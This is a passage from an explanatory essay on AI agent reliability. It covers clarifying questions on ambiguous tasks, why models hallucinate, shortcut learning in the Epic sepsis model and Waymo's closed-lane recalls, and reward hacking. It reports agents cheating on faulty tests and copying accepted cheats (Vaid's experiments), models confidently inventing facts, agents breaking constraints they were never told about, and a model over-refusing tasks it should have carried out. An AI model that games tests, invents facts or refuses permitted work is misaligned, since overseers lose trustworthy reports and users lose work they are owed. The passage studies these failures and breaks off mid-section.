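AgentAbstain tests whether an agent stops, while *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how ambiguous or missing information affects the work itself. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks, such as setting file permissions or transcribing audio. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do or access) were ambiguous or missing.

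The researchers combined five models with four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model's tools and controls what text the model receives. They ran each combination three times on every version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every constraint in the complete version. The table gives the results as percentages.

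| Version | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
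| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal or context was unclear. When the constraints were left out, they finished just as often but nearly always broke a rule. The zero in the last row is partly a result of the test's design, because an agent is unlikely to follow a rule it was never told. Even so, a finished task is poor evidence that the agent respected limits the user forgot to mention.

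Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run in which the agent asked and waited counted as unfinished. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This estimate assumes that a reply would supply everything missing. Replies would have helped most when the goal was missing. They would have helped little with missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about those.

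How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. On the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The harness's effect on success varied by model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT models did best on the complete versions and worst on the incomplete ones, so success on complete tasks was a poor guide to success on incomplete ones.

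### Why training favours guessing

Most training and test items reward an immediate answer and give no credit for a clarifying question. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. An assistant that guesses scores 0.5 on average, while one that asks which reading is meant scores 0 because the item ends before anyone replies. Training on such scores favours guessing, even if a real user could have answered the question in five seconds. Human raters can have the same effect when they compare single replies, since an answer usually looks more helpful than a question.

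Su and Cardie explain their results this way, but they didn't train any models to test the explanation. Some of the evidence from AgentAbstain fits it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was hardly better than V3.2 at telling the two kinds of task apart, but it was more likely to act, as we would expect if training rewarded action. Later Claude and Gemini models got better at telling the tasks apart, so models can improve without guessing more.

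Developers can reward models for asking clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators judged a question by the answer it eventually led to. If a direct answer did equally well, it was preferred, which discouraged needless questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a points system for training. Answering too early loses 2 points and asking an irrelevant question loses 0.8. A question gains 0.8 if it covers some of the missing information and 1 if it covers all of it. The researchers set these values by hand and used the same ones for every task, so a wrong guess loses the same number of points whether it leads the model to misplace a file or delete it.

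### When to ask

A better rule takes the cost of the mistake into account. The assistant should ask when

chance of misreading × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose the manager writes "finalize the shortlist". The assistant thinks she wants it to email the five applicants, but there is a 20% chance that she only wants the file saved. If it emails them by mistake, she will spend 50 minutes fixing the mistake. Guessing would take an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes of her time, while answering a question would take 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the only risk is saving the file in the wrong format, which takes 5 minutes to undo, guessing would take an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute, and the assistant should go ahead. Asking saves time on average when the chance of misreading is above 2/50 = 4% in the first case and 2/5 = 40% in the second.

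This rule assumes that the answer would remove the risk completely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version from decision theory:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

The assistant asks the manager its question if the time it expects to save is greater than the time the question takes. If her reply would probably be vague and only lower the chance of misreading from 20% to 15%, the question saves 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 minutes on average and is barely worth asking. If the assistant would do the same thing whatever she said, the question saves no time.

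Dong and colleagues had models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons. One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which developers have to tune for each task.

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with simulated users who could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. Asking beforehand often didn't help, because the correction supplied the same information. Acting first works only if the user would notice the mistake and could still reverse it, and the manager can't unsend an invitation that an applicant has already read.

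The weakest part of the rule is that the assistant has to estimate the chance of misreading. If it sees only one meaning of "finalize", it will put the chance at zero and won't ask, however serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Those consequences are also hard to estimate, since the assistant may not know what a mistaken invitation would do to the hospital's reputation.

Questions also become less useful as the work proceeds. Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and gave it back to the agent at set points. In one set of tool-use tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was 40% when the agent never learned the goal and 80% when it knew the goal from the start. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through the expected work gave 78%, but by three-tenths the figure was 50%, and by seven-tenths there was no benefit. Supplying missing inputs,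 such as the source of the data, stayed useful for longer. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions unprompted, their first came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is too late for most questions about the goal.

### Choosing a question

If the assistant decides to ask, it still has to choose a question. One method is to pick the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants:

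expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. With n equally likely possibilities, it is log₂ n. Suppose "finalize" could equally well mean saving the shortlist as a Word document, saving it as a PDF, emailing it to the director or inviting the applicants. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. "Should I send anything to anyone?" leaves two possibilities whatever the answer, so it reduces the uncertainty by 1 bit. "Do you want a PDF?" leaves one possibility if the answer is yes and three if it is no. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits, so this question reduces it by only 0.81 bits on average.

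Real requests have too many possible meanings to list. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, therefore trained a small model to write questions on tasks where they knew the user's true goal. A simulated user answered each question, and the reward was the change in how probable the model found that goal:

reward = [log P(goal after the reply) − log P(goal before the question)] / length of the goal in tokens

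The model scored zero if it asked no questions and lost points for any question that made the true goal look less likely. The simulated user gave information only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking vague ones.

Deng and colleagues tested the model on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell to 23.0%.

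The gain is small partly because missing information was not the agents' main problem. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions and 17.8% with the trained model's help. When the researchers gave it the user's full intentions at the start, it still succeeded only 18% of the time, so clarification had achieved nearly all the improvement possible from full information.

Information gain also doesn't account for stakes. Finding out whether the manager wants a PDF or a Word document can remove as much uncertainty as finding out whether to email the applicants, but only the second answer prevents a serious mistake. In one set of tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, methods based on reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as one based on the value of information, but with GPT-5.4 mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

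### Can an assistant ask too much?

An assistant that asks about everything is not much use. If the manager has to answer ten questions about a shortlist, she might as well read the applications herself. She may also start to click "yes" without reading the questions, even the important one.

The experiments give this objection some support. Deng and colleagues found that success rose from about 15% to over 21% as they allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracted the agent. Liu and colleagues strictly instructed models to refuse or ask whenever a request was unclear, contradictory or impossible with the available tools. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too ready to act, went from passing 40% of pairs to 63%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 51%, because it now held back on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%.

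However, asking often is not necessarily a fault. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 over-asks because it asked questions in 52% of sessions. That seems harsh, since all of those tasks lacked some information, although an agent could have completed some of them anyway. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models more fairly, on whether they ask useful questions and stop at the right time. By that measure, Llama 4 Scout usually worked out what the user wanted but took too long, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did well with few questions.

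I think the objection is right about asking more questions in general but not about choosing questions better, because better questions can reduce both mistakes and interruptions. In household tasks with simulated users, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. That was about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked, and the method needed far fewer questions.

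She and colleagues got a similar result with a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The program checks whether the tool suits the request, whether every value comes from the user or an earlier step, and whether the request has another plausible reading. Compared with an AI judge that had no such procedure, the program cut the share of misread actions that got through from 44.3% to 2.1% on one test and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second test, it also interrupted 13% of the tasks that were going well, while the judge interrupted 31%.

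Simulated users don't get annoyed or become unavailable, so these experiments provide little evidence of how interruptions affect real people. For small matters, an assistant can avoid interrupting by stating how it read the request. The manager can check a statement like "I counted only hospital payroll experience" in a few seconds. Huang and colleagues advise users to start by stating what the agent may do and which data it may use, since agents rarely ask about either.

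## Invented facts: why models guess when they do not know

An assistant can understand a request and still not know the answer. Suppose the hospital manager asks when a small college first offered the payroll certificate on Farida's application. The assistant has no record of the date and replies "2011", which is wrong. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination. It differs from sycophancy because the manager has expressed no view for the assistant to agree with. It also differs from a false report of finished work because it concerns the outside world rather than the assistant's own actions.

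In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such answers to the statistics of learning from text and to tests that reward guessing.

### From predicting text to stating falsehoods

A base model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. From many sentences about when people were born, the model has learned that a date comes next, so it writes one whether or not it has seen that person's birthday.

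Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. In the judging task, half the examples are valid statements and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any base model can act as the judge. If there are E plausible falsehoods, it accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid statements, they prove that

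error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text.

The proof follows from the two ways a judge can fail. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability, and the missing probability must have gone elsewhere. When δ is small, little of it can have gone to statements above the threshold, and the valid statements below the threshold can hold at most V/E in total, so the rest has gone to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the judging task.

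A model that has no information about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the examples. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also about how often the model writes a wrong date.

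The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models can copy them, so the assumption, if anything, understates the problem. The bound is useful only if δ is small and falsehoods greatly outnumber valid answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would tend to make that adjustment.

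A judge can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". Language models read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and got the count right. A better model can fix that kind of error but can't work out a birthday that was never in its data.

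### Facts that appear only once

How many facts is a model likely to have missed? A second theorem estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It builds on an idea of Alan Turing's: if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. For N training examples, of which a share s are facts that appear once,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

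with a probability of at least 99%. E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That summary needs a lot of data. If δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million.

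The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, that this answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that it can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Birthdays fit these assumptions quite well, but payroll rules fit less well because knowing one rule can help a model infer another.

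The guaranteed errors come from facts the model never saw, and the number of facts it saw only once indicates how many unseen facts there are. A model may also be wrong about facts it saw once, because it may not retain them. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in so many places.

### How grading rewards guessing

Training after the base-model stage could teach a model to say "I don't know". Most tests discourage this, for the same reason they discourage clarifying questions. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer with invented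 details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that language models used as graders often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table shows what their scores would be if each wrong answer lost three points.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
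|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which contradicts its own formula.) A model with confidence p then expects

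p − 3 × (1 − p)

points from answering. If it is 60% sure, it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. If it is 80% sure, it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer. The two options are equal at 75%.

They want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of better-known tests reward guessing. Stating the threshold also matters, because a model that knows it can adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

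### Calibration

The rule helps only if a model that is "60% sure" is right about 60% of the time. A model is calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. The model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated, but it will almost always be wrong if it has to name a date. To avoid the error, it has to abstain when its confidence is low.

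Pretraining tends to make models well calibrated because it penalises probabilities that don't match the text. Later training optimises for other rewards and can undo this. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, a result that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

Training models to reason may also make them less willing to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues across 20 datasets, in which such training worsened abstention by 24% on average, though they compared only two pairs of models. It also discusses an experiment in which training on school maths problems made a model hallucinate more when using tools, which it attributes to the model having learned always to produce an answer. But in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning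 models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. Reasoning itself may therefore matter less than whether training ever rewards a model for declining to answer.

### How often current models invent facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the hallucination rate is

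wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Because it leaves out the questions the model got right, it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

The published accuracy and net score are enough to work out the other figures in this table. Because the scores are rounded, the last column could be off by several points.

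| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It lacks the right answer on only about a fifth of questions, but on those questions it still answers wrongly more often than it declines to answer.

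Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) says the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which is an overstatement. Voss also reports that it answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers can make up at most about 2.3% of the total. A low rate doesn't always mean a model is useful. The lowest rate outside the Gemini 4 family, 8%, belongs to the tiny LFM3-1.7B, which probably declines most questions. Among larger models, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes June rates from the same test of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

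Net scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. Fable 5.2 reached 67 on version 1.1, which is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer.

Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones, according to developers' own reports. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

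In everyday use most questions are easier, and error rates can be much lower. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader that could search the web. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, because a response makes many claims. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. That figure doesn't show how often the newer model still makes false claims.

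Results also depend on whether the model is given a source. In Vectara's test, models summarise a document and are scored on how many of their claims the document doesn't support. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* lists GPT-5.5 among the best current models on this test, at 9.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. But on AA-Omniscience, Opus 4.7 had the better net score in April, 26 against 20. A hospital that wants summaries of its own files should therefore give more weight to a test like Vectara's.

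Invented facts do most harm when people don't check them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with citations that AI had made up, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 cases that didn't exist. The rise may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer checking by courts.

### Does a model have to invent facts?

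The theorems don't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished assistant, though they are sometimes read that way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. This is consistent with the bound, because such a program would have a large δ: it would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in the text it learned from. A base model can also write "I don't know", but it is trained to do so only about as often as people do in similar text.

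Abstaining has drawbacks, though. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) proves that for some classes of mathematical question, any computable system that never gives a wrong answer must leave many questions unanswered. This result concerns guarantees in principle and doesn't estimate how often real assistants err. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' general knowledge, shows the trade-off in practice. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama abstained more, so it invented facts on 30% of questions while Gemma did so on 59%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would frustrate many users.

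### Would different scoring change behaviour?

OpenAI argues that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers build models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues didn't test this by changing a benchmark and observing what developers did.

Developers can discourage guessing by rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards of this kind substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which models became more accurate on the questions they answered but got fewer right overall. A developer competing on overall accuracy alone would have a reason to avoid that loss.

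The closest thing to a real-world trial of penalising wrong answers is a change Artificial Analysis made to its main ranking. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company removed a general-knowledge test and added AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. Models have since scored much better, but much of the gain comes from knowing more. GPT-5.5, which came out after the change, still gave a wrong answer instead of declining on most of the questions it couldn't get right. The penalty may be too small, because at one point per wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure.

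A model that learns to abstain when a test states the penalty may still guess when users state none. The manager could set a threshold herself by asking the assistant to give the date of the certificate only if it is at least 90% sure. *I-CALM* (2026) studies a related method that states the rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt, without changing the model. But DeepSeek-V3 did not follow a simpler request of this kind when it invented Kalai's birthday.

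I think better scoring is worth adopting, since the present scoring favours guesses, but it can only help with errors that the model has some reason to doubt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a guess, because models also repeat common misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a misconception will answer even with a penalty of 3. Asking the same question several times won't reliably expose the error either, because although guesses tend to vary, as the three birthdays did, a model can give the same learned falsehood every time.

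## Learned shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions

A model can score well on a test by learning something other than the task. Suppose the hospital trains its own model to sort applications for payroll jobs, using 1,000 old ones that staff marked as suitable or unsuitable. For years a recruitment agency sent most of the good applicants and put their CVs into its own template. A model can do well on these records by recognising the template, without learning anything about payroll.

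The template is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. Nobody chose it, whereas the builders of the health-care algorithm chose cost as a stand-in for illness.

Suppose judging by the template gives the right answer for 95% of the old applications. The hospital then drops the agency and advertises publicly, and the template gives the right answer only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Testing the model on other old applications would not reveal the problem, because the template works for 95% of those too.

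Most models would use the template along with other information. Their accuracy is

accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × b

where h is the share of cases in which the shortcut points to the right answer, a is the model's accuracy on those cases, and b is its accuracy on the others.

| What the model relies on | Accuracy when the template is right (a) | Accuracy when it misleads (b) | Old applications (h = 95%) | New applications (h = 50%) |
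|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the template | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Mostly the template | 99% | 30% | 95.6% | 64.5% |
| Mostly work experience | 96% | 87% | 95.6% | 91.5% |

The last two models score the same on the old applications, but the first of the two makes about four times as many mistakes on the new ones. The hospital could tell them apart by testing only on the old applications where the template is misleading, but it would have to suspect the template already.

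In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed that real models differ in this way. They trained groups of models that were identical except for the random numbers used in training. Within each group, the models scored about the same on ordinary test data. But the scores of models trained to detect eye disease varied much more when the researchers tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The researchers called the problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score leave open which of several models the training will produce. Those models were small by today's standards, but the argument applies to models of any size, because a test can't show which of two rules a model has learned if both give the same answers on all the test data.

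### New populations: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients. A model's AUC is the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and Epic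 disputed the study.

The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but calls its definition of sepsis, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

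Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to its poor results. This would be a shortcut, because doctors often order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A model that relied on such orders would look accurate on past records but would not give doctors an early warning.

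Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trains this version on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the first version in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Unlike the first version, it still performed fairly well when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis.

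The new version still behaved differently from place to place:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before then (last row). Michigan's own threshold caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all its sepsis cases.

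The study can't show how well the new version works without local training, because all four health systems had trained it on their own patients. It also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, Epic said 95 health-care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Rare situations: Waymo and closed freeway lanes

A system can do well on average and still fail in situations it seldom meets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of all driving, so that figure is little evidence of how well the cars handle them.

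*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes at least 13 cases that spring in which its cars drove into construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one.

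The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In one, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. A day later, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

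By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. It had no lasting fix, so it kept the cars off freeways for the time being. A separate recall the same day covered a fault that Waymo had already corrected, in which cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

These documents establish what the cars did, but say little about why. The June recall report says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane needs better perception, while one that recognises it and enters anyway needs different priorities. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form. The report says Waymo restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify the root causes, but doesn't say what they were.

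The incidents look like functional insufficiencies, since the report mentions no broken part. But a coding error could have produced the same behaviour, and a software update could fix either problem. The report doesn't show that the cars had learned a shortcut or that their training included too few closed lanes.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on an earlier Waymo recall, says that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. In that case, the problem was how the car responded to the hazard.

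The June update clearly wasn't enough, but the counts can't show whether it helped. Eleven incidents in about six weeks could be better or worse than before, depending on how many closed lanes the cars passed, and the reports don't give that number.

### Small changes of wording

For a language model, a change in conditions can be as small as a different phrase. The bias audits found that the dialect of a question can change the advice a model gives.

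A test that asks each question only once can hide this problem. A model that scores 80% might always answer the same 80% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest, or it might have an 80% chance on every question, depending on the wording. In the second case, if each wording gave the model an independent 80% chance, it would answer a question correctly in all of five wordings only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Testers can distinguish the two cases by asking each question in several ways and counting how many the model gets right every time.

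### Passing the test instead of doing the task

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the check that decides whether work is good enough, so as to pass without doing what the check was supposed to measure. A student who memorises last year's exam answers is doing a mild form of this. An AI agent might write a program that satisfies the tests but doesn't solve the problem, or forge evidence that it finished the work.

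Training can encourage shortcuts because the program that scores the model's work gives the same reward to anything that passes. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time and a trick passes 90% of the time. The trick then earns three times as much reward on average, so if the model happens to try it, training will make it more common.

The behaviour can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass every test. They were instructed not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

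In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In later experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' programs, labeled to show which ones the automatic check had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every cheater in the first experiment wrote its own code rather than copying a teammate's.

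Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the check accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record labelled as accepted.

Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted". Agents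 with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, but no agent cheated on the next problem.

These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Every problem had a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

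### Telling reward hacking from misreading

An agent that misreads a request misunderstands what the user wants. In reward hacking, the agent may understand what the user wants and pursue the measure anyway, but the result can look the same. Suppose a program at the hospital accepts any shortlist of five people whose applications mention payroll, and the assistant includes Daniel. It may have thought the manager meant supermarket payroll, or it may have known better and listed him because the program would accept him.

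Two experiments could help to separate these explanations:

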